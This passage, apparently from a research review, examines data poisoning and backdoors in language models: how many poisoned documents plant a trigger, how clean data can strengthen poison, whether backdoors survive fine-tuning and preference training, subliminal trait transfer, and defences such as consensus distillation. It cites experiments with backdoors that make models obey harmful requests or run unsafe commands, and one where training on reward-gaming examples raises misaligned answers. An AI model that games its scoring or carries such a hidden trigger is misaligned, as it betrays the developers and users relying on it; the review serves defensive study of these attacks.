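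Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder behaviour: making a model that operates a computer run a fixed unsafe command. With 250 documents, the success rate was 0% for models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, even when one success in 32 attempts was enough for a prompt to count. These results mean that 250 documents is not a general threshold, but they do not contradict the earlier result, because Hu and colleagues measured success after several further stages of training and ran each of these set-ups only once.

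Two of the runs seem to show a larger training set diluting the poison. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the attack's success rate was 21% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 40 billion tokens, and 0.8% for the larger model, trained on 100 billion. However, success rates in three runs of the larger model with more poison ranged from 4% to 20%, so chance could explain much of the gap.

Larger models seem easier to poison when the training data stay the same. Hu and colleagues trained all three model sizes on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison. With the more effective of their two triggers, the attack's success rate rose from 13% for the smallest model to 93% for the largest. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned fine-tuning examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter model, though it used few runs for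 each number of examples. If larger models learn backdoors from fewer examples, this could offset a small amount of dilution and keep the required number of poisoned documents roughly constant.

The share of training text that is poisoned may still matter when the poison has no trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) added text that favours one company over a rival, then checked which company the model preferred. They used models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and kept the poisoned share fixed. At a share of 0.01%, the smallest model was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens and the largest on about 5.2 million, but the shift in preference after pretraining was roughly the same at every size. If only the number of poisoned documents mattered, the shift should have been larger in the larger models,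 unless it had already levelled off in the smallest ones.

Getting 250 poisoned documents into a training set can also take many more than 250 attempts. Graf and colleagues estimated that an attempt to post a comment on a random web page has about a 0.13% chance of putting that comment in the training data, because most pages have no comments and filters remove much of the rest. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents in.

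### When clean data strengthen the poison

In all these experiments, mixing clean data with the poison either weakened the poison's effect or made little difference. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where clean data make the effect much stronger.

Their main experiment builds on subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up a trait that the output doesn't show. They told Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 5,000 of these lists and asked it ordinary questions, with and without the name Michael.

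The copy never answered in German when trained on the poisoned lists alone. The researchers then added lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. With 100,000 of these added, the copy answered in German on 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

Extra training does not explain this. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the full mixture still gave 0%, and training on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones gave at most 4%. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate was zero when the data was all clean or all poisoned, and it peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned. A repeat run with that mixture gave 37%, so the height of the peak is uncertain.

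The effect also appeared without subliminal learning:

- **Bird names.** Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from Michael, answered with bird names that went out of use after the 19th century. About 8% of its replies to Michael on other topics then sounded like those of someone from that period. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with modern names, raised this to 72%.
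- **Gaming the score.** The poisoned examples showed an assistant exploiting the way its work was scored, under a system prompt that asked for this. When all 970 training examples were poisoned, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people. When only 20% were poisoned, the rate was 15.7%. The untrained model's rate was 4.3%.
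- **Digits.** A small image classifier saw 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label 7. It also saw correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When the researchers put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier called 9.8% of them 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, it called 60.5% of them 7.

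In the digit experiment, the classifier almost always labeled patched images of 0 to 4 as 7, whether or not the training set included clean data. The poisoned images alone were therefore enough to create a backdoor for the digits they showed. Adding clean images extended the backdoor to digits the adversary had never poisoned.

### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. Every poisoned example has two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael). Because the two always occur together, the poisoned data alone does not determine which of them predicts German. Clean examples contain the task but neither the trigger nor German, so they rule out the task as the predictor.

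Let t be the part of the trait that the model attributes to the task and g the part it attributes to the trigger. A poisoned example should give t + g = 1, and a clean example should give t = 0. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, ridge regression minimizes

n_p(1 − t − g)² + n_c t² + at² + cg².

The last two terms are the penalty on large coefficients, which keeps the model close to where it started. The task affects the input much more than a single name does, so a small coefficient on it is enough to explain the trait. Attributing the trait to the task is therefore cheap, and a is much smaller than c. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

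g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)).

The table uses the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with 5,000 poisoned examples.

| Clean examples | Attributed to the task (t) | Attributed to the trigger (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

In the first row, the model fits the poison almost perfectly. But an ordinary question contains no list of numbers, so the part attributed to the task has no effect, and only g affects the answer to a question from Michael. Adding clean data cannot raise g above 1/(1 + c/n_p), which is 0.77 here and 0.25 with 500 poisoned examples. This is consistent with the finding that Qwen3-8B learned nothing from 400 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones and began to answer in German at about 500.

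Measurements of the model's internal activations also support the explanation. Clarke and colleagues compared the activations before and after fine-tuning, and expressed the difference as a percentage of the change caused by an instruction to answer in German. Training on poison alone moved the activations 14% of the way toward German for prompts from Michael and 7% for prompts with other names, too little to change the answers. Training on the mixture moved them 82% of the way for Michael and only about 4% for the others.

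### Which clean data have this effect

In the regression, clean data help only to the extent that they share the poison's task. Clarke and colleagues tested this by changing the clean examples. In the German experiment, replacing all the number lists with general instructions and answers gave a rate of 0%. Replacing half of the lists reduced the rate from 34% to between 10% and 28%, depending on who had written the answers. In the digit experiment, adding 9,000 images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered the rate to 6.2%.

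The boundary was less sharp in the scoring experiment. The misalignment rate was 6.7% with poison alone and 15.7% with the original clean data, which were the model's own answers to similar tasks. It was 9.7% with general instructions, 8.8% with coding tasks, 7.6% with science and logic questions and 6.0% with school mathematics. The trigger was also essential, since removing the names from the number lists eliminated the German replies in every setting tested.

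When there is very little poison, even closely matched clean data can weaken it. With 500 poisoned lists, the highest rates in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000, where batches of 128 contained less than one poisoned list on average. The regression has no batches, so it cannot explain this result. It also cannot explain why Gemma-3-4b-it, another open model, learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data. If the clean task matches perfectly, the regression predicts that poison is most effective at 50% of the mixture, but the effect in the German experiment peaked at about 30%. Clarke and colleagues treat the regression as a simplified hypothesis.

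These results come from fine-tuning two small language models and one image classifier on data built for the purpose, and nobody has shown the effect in pretraining. Clean data weaken some other kinds of poison. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that mixing in enough trusted clean data can weaken an attack that survives data filtering.

The explanation suggests why Souly and colleagues saw no strengthening in their Llama runs. They always included equal numbers of poisoned examples and refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, and varied only the number of unrelated instructions. The necessary contrast was therefore present at every dataset size.

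The main consequence for developers is that testing a suspicious dataset on its own can miss a backdoor. The 5,000 number lists would pass such a test but still create a backdoor when combined with harmless data.

### Comparing the counts with the bounds

In the realizable case, the best guarantee on targeted error is of order dη, or dk/n, where d is the VC dimension. If k and d stay fixed while n grows, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but if d grows as fast as n, it doesn't shrink. In the agnostic case, the bound is of order √(dη), which shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, when k and d are fixed.

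Language models could meet that condition when developers scale them in the usual way. If d is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, and n is 20 tokens per parameter, then d/n is the same for every model and dη depends only on k. The formula would then predict a constant poison count. This prediction holds only when the model grows along with the data.

| Comparison | Increase in n | dη at a fixed k | Observed |
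|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 22-fold | unchanged if d grows with the parameters | 250 documents enough for both |
| same model, half to double the usual text | 4-fold | falls to a quarter | similar success |
| same chat model, 1,000 to 100,000 fine-tuning examples | 100-fold | falls to a hundredth | about 4 more poisoned examples for 80% success |

In the last two rows the model stays the same, so growth in d cannot explain why the clean data made so little difference.

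This calculation applies a worst-case bound and is not a theorem about transformers. The observations do not contradict the bound, which Hanneke and colleagues proved for a majority vote over many small parts of the data, whereas developers train a language model once on all of it. The bound also covers only test inputs from the clean distribution, where the trigger practically never occurs. For networks of this size it guarantees nothing, because with d equal to the number of parameters and 250 documents counted as 420,000 tokens, dη is about 21,000, far above 1.

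Manoj and Blum's result for backdoors in linear classifiers is a closer match, because its poison count does not depend on the amount of clean data. The count grows with d, so larger models could need more poison under this result, but it is only a sufficient number, and real models may need far less. Feature learning, which Seddik and Seddik studied, only partly explains why the count stays constant.

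### Why average quality can follow share while backdoors follow count

Average quality seems to follow a different rule. Halder and colleagues found that perplexity on clean text rises roughly as a power of the poisoned share of the training data. A small example shows how both rules can hold in the same model.

Suppose a model has two scores, v for features that occur in all text and w for the trigger, both starting at zero. The training target is v = 0 on clean examples and v + w = 1 on poisoned examples. Each clean example moves v 1% of the way back to zero. Each poisoned example raises each score by 1% of the gap between v + w and 1.

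If about 1,000 clean examples separate one poisoned example from the next, v returns almost to zero before the next one arrives. Its average over training is then at most about η, the poison share. Clean examples do not change w, because they do not contain the trigger, so after k poisoned examples w is about 1 − 0.99^k.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Average of v | Final w |
|---|---|---|---|
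| 100 | 100,000 | below 0.1% | 0.63 |
| 250 | 250,000 | below 0.1% | 0.92 |
| 250 | 25 million | below 0.001% | 0.92 |

Using a hundred times more clean data makes the harm to ordinary text a hundred times smaller but doesn't weaken the backdoor. The example also reproduces a mild form of what Clarke and colleagues found. Without any clean data, v and w rise together and stop at 0.5, so the trigger alone has only about half its full effect.

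Real models differ from this in at least two ways. Clean training slowly weakens their backdoors, so ordinary text must have some effect on the parameters that respond to the trigger. Also, in the example, a learning rate 16 times lower would require about 16 times as many poisoned examples, but GPT-3.5-turbo required 4.5 times as many.

The preference for one company over another that Graf and colleagues studied probably behaves more like v. Clean text also mentions both companies, and those mentions counteract the poison.

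## Whether the error survives later training stages

Developers rarely release a language model straight after pretraining. Later training can remove an error, leave it in place or change its form, so a bound or measurement from one stage may not hold for the finished model.

### How one stage feeds the next

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model on example responses (supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning) and then on pairs of responses that people have compared (preference training). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to the comparisons, then use an algorithm such as PPO to move the language model toward high-scoring responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a reward model. Developers may also distil the trained model (the teacher) by training another model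 (the student) on its outputs.

The next training stage starts from the poisoned model. If that stage is preference training, PPO and DPO also keep the new model close to the fine-tuned one by penalizing large departures from it. In distillation, the student trains on the teacher's outputs, including its errors. Distillation can still help, because the teacher averages out some of the noise in the original labels (*Residual-as-Teacher*, 2026). But *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that students can pick up a teacher's wrong predictions more readily than its correct ones, especially when the teacher's loss is high.

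### Backdoors that faded and backdoors that persisted

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported that the effects of poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data could outlast later training. The same year, Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors they had planted persisted through supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, according to *Beyond Safe Data* (2026). Results for newer models are mixed.

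Later training made some backdoors almost completely ineffective. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues put their poisoned Pythia model through simulated safety training, and the backdoor's success rate fell to almost 0%. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models during instruction tuning, so that a trigger phrase made them comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) gave a success rate above 90%, but DPO or PPO on clean data then reduced it to nearly zero.

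Other effects persisted through later training. The unsafe-command backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining still worked after several later stages. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned the reasoning examples of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, then applied DPO with 10,000 mathematical comparisons, and the attack still succeeded more than half the time. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studied ordinary text instead of an attack. Models whose pretraining data portrayed AI more positively stayed better aligned than the baselines after identical fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 comparisons.

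One possible explanation is that later training removes a behaviour only if it covers similar situations. The comparisons Sanderson and colleagues used were about harmful requests, so they directly discouraged the backdoor's behaviour. But the experiments also differ in model, amount of poison and training method, so they cannot show whether this explanation is correct.

### Poison at two stages

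Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned the preference data. With Qwen3 1.7B, poisoning up to 4% of the refusal examples had no effect after clean DPO. Poisoning 1.5% of the comparisons alone gave a success rate of 92.8%, and poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the comparisons gave 100%. The percentages refer to different datasets, so the number of poisoned examples was not fixed, although they describe this as splitting a fixed budget.

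With PPO, poisoning either stage alone achieved almost nothing, while poisoning both worked on the larger models. The training objective suggests why. If the penalty for leaving the fine-tuned model has strength β, the best policy (the model that produces the responses) gives each response a probability proportional to

(its probability under the fine-tuned model) × e^(reward/β).

Suppose the reward model scores a harmful reply 5β above or below a safe one:

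| Chance of a harmful reply after fine-tuning | Reward model | Chance after preference training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | poisoned, favours it by 5β | 0.15% |
| 50% | clean, opposes it by 5β | 0.7% |
| 50% | poisoned, favours it by 5β | 99.3% |

A poisoned reward model can therefore do little unless the language model already produces the behaviour fairly often.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without removing it. Their evidence is limited, because in the two-stage tests the poisoned preference data replaced the clean data instead of following it. When they ran clean DPO first and then PPO with a poisoned reward model, the backdoor from instruction tuning did not return, although a backdoor planted during DPO did persist.

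Testing each stage separately can still miss a danger, just as Clarke and colleagues found for testing each dataset separately. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, found that a defence designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another.

### From comparisons to rewards to behaviour

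Corrupted comparisons shift the reward model, and the reward error then shifts the policy. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues proved a bound that covers both steps in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024). They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of p features, and that the chance that people prefer one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in reward. In their setup, an adversary inspects the dataset and alters a share η of the comparisons.

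The learner first removes comparisons whose features are outliers. It then fits a reward function to the fraction 1−η of the data that it fits best, and passes this function to a corruption-robust method for offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a fixed dataset.

The result depends on coverage, ξ, which measures how much the compared responses differ in every feature direction. For example, suppose people prefer the more polite of two responses 70% of the time. The true reward for politeness is then ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. An adversary reverses 10 of 1,000 comparisons, all of them ones that the polite response had won. An ordinary fit gives:

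| Comparisons that differ in politeness | Coverage ξ | Share of these reversed, η/ξ | Estimated reward for politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1% | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.41 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 20% | 0 |
| 40 | 0.04 | 25% | −0.20 |

In the last row, a policy that maximizes the estimated reward always chooses the ruder response and loses 0.85 each time. In general, if the reward model's estimate for every response is within e of the true reward, the policy's choice is at most 2e worse than the best response, because the estimate may be e too high for the chosen response and e too low for the best one.

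For tasks with a single step, the theorem of Mandal and colleagues bounds the policy's loss of true reward, with probability at least 1−δ, by

f(η) + 2C√p × (η/ξ) × e^(2L + √ln(1/(2δη))).

Here f(η) is the error of the reinforcement-learning method when the reward is correct, L is the maximum length of a feature vector and C is a constant. The theorem requires enough data and ξ ≥ 5η. Halving the coverage doubles the part of the bound that comes from the reward error.

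The bound is weak in practice. With L = 1, δ = 5% and η = 1%, the exponential is about 102. Unless C is below 1, the bound then exceeds the largest possible loss, 2√p, even at ξ = 1. Coverage must also fall as features are added. When L = 1, the squared difference between two responses is at most 4, and this total is spread over p directions, so ξ cannot exceed 4/p. With 1,000 features, the theorem therefore applies only if at most 0.08% of the comparisons are corrupted.

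Tasks with many steps are harder still. For the reinforcement-learning method that Mandal and colleagues use, f(η) is of order H³η/ξ, where H is the number of steps. At ξ = 0.1 and η = 0.01%, H³η/ξ is 0.001 for one step and 1 for ten. The method also needs separate coverage of how actions lead from one situation to the next. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) has the same two coverage requirements, because comparisons give only differences in reward.

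Under weaker coverage assumptions, Mandal and colleagues obtain error bounds of order √η or η^(1/4). Reducing the poisoned fraction η by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the bound by a factor of 10 or about 3, respectively. The researchers leave nonlinear rewards and language models for future work.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, the hidden transfer of traits that Clarke and colleagues used in their German experiment. They told a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A copy of the original model trained on these lists also came to prefer owls.

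A short calculation explains why this can happen when both models start from the same parameters. Let the teacher's training move its parameters by Δ. Its output on any input then changes by about JΔ, where J holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. If the student takes one small gradient step to match that output, it moves by αJᵀJΔ, where α is the learning rate. The overlap between the two moves is

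Δᵀ(αJᵀJΔ) = α|JΔ|² ≥ 0,

so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, show that if the teacher took a single step to improve at some task, the student's step also improves its performance on that task or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a model's output on number prompts is u + v, and u also controls its preference for owls. The teacher raises u by 0.1, which raises the output by 0.1. With α = 0.5, the student raises u and v by 0.05 each, so it acquires half of the teacher's increase in preference. In a model whose output is v − u, the same training signal would lower u.

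The argument holds only near the starting point that the teacher and student share. Over many steps, the derivatives change, and the student can match the teacher's outputs in ways unrelated to the trait. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) therefore treats the theorem of Cloud and colleagues as local, with no guarantee for a full training run.

In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) tested when a trait stops passing from teacher to student in a small network. The teacher learned to recognize digits, and the student learned only to copy three unrelated outputs of the teacher on random noise. When the teacher's learning rate was 0.001, the student recognized 50% of digits, compared with 10% for guessing. At a learning rate of 0.01, the teacher was still 95% accurate, but its parameters had moved so far that the student did no better than chance.

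In language models, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the effect to one direction in the model's internal activations. An instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations along this direction, and the student learns a similar shift. Traits that such a shift could not produce generally did not transfer. The paper found no transfer with plain gradient descent, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that transfer did occur with a much higher learning rate.

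Tang and colleagues also found that the models need not share a starting point. They measured how much training on a teacher's numbers raised the student's probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal:

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control run | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
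| different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models was usually weak, but the largest increase in the third row was 61 points. Part of the signal may not depend on the model. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers with the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

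Preference data can also carry traits. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) found that the effect sometimes grew in a second round of training. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits in selected comparisons transferred to different student models.

A judge model can pass a preference to a student model through scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a judge with a favourite animal scored a student's invented words or numbers. The student's preference moved slightly toward that animal in 17 of 48 settings, but Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family. Sanderson and colleagues regard this type of reinforcement learning as robust to poisoned preference data, but they assume that fixed rules produce the scores.

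*Phantom Transfer* found that subliminal transfer can outlast data filtering.

### Keeping what several teachers agree on

One defence is to learn only what several sources teach, which does not require finding the bad examples. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, July 2026) proposes fine-tuning a separate teacher on each source's data. The teachers jointly write new responses to all the training prompts, and a fresh copy of the base model learns from these responses.

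The simplest rule gives each next word the lowest probability any teacher gives it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If one teacher gives "panda" 40% and another gives it 5%, averaging gives 22.5%, but this rule gives 5% before rescaling. A variant keeps a change from the base model only if all the teachers moved in the same direction.

| Setting | Wanted behaviour kept | Unwanted behaviour left |
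|---|---|---|
| each source adds its own opening word | closing joke in 94% of responses | none in 320 responses |
| each source carries a hidden animal preference | closing joke in 86% | 0.55 points above the base model |
| one to three of four teachers learned bad medical advice | 86–88% accuracy on a language task | 2.5–5% bad advice |

The base model scored 66% on the language task. Pooling the data or averaging the teachers' parameters kept more of the unwanted behaviour.

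Requiring unanimity can also remove useful behaviour. The joke disappeared completely when one of four sources did not teach it. Requiring only three teachers to agree restored the joke in 115 of 128 responses, but the same rule let through 36 bad medical answers out of 80 when three teachers had learned bad advice.

The method allows for an adversary who corrupts every example from one source, whereas certificates from voting hold only for a limited number of corrupted examples. However, the method offers no certificate. It assumes that more sources teach the wanted behaviour than any unwanted one, which fails if sources collude or one adversary poses as several. Because every teacher starts from the same base model, they may also share a backdoor from pretraining. Narang and colleagues tested the training method only with supervised fine-tuning.

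### Which guarantees extend to a whole pipeline

Differential privacy gives the guarantee that extends most easily to later training stages. If pretraining is differentially private, any later training that uses only the resulting model and clean data, including distillation, keeps the same guarantee against pretraining poison. If the adversary poisons several stages and each is private, the factors by which the error can grow at each stage multiply. With ε = 0.1 and 10 changed examples in each of two stages, the error can grow by at most a factor of e², from 3% to about 22%.

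Certificates from voting cover the whole pipeline only if each voter goes through every stage on its own separate data. Ghitu and Wicker's certificates cover only fine-tuning. However, developers can extend the guarantee to a single model by distilling the vote into it. Suppose the vote labels 10,000 prompts and 9,900 of the labels are certified against the assumed poison. The poison can then change at most 100 labels, so the distilled model needs a guarantee against 100 changed labels.

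Parameter tracking can also, in principle, continue through later training stages, because each stage can start from the set of possible parameters the previous one ended with. But the intervals are already wide by then, so the bounds for the next stage are even looser.

Bounds from learning theory and robust statistics generally cover one training stage. They limit error for one loss and one distribution of clean data, and the next stage usually changes both. Mandal and colleagues' theorem connects two stages by using the reward error as an input to the policy bound, but it does not cover poison already in the language model.
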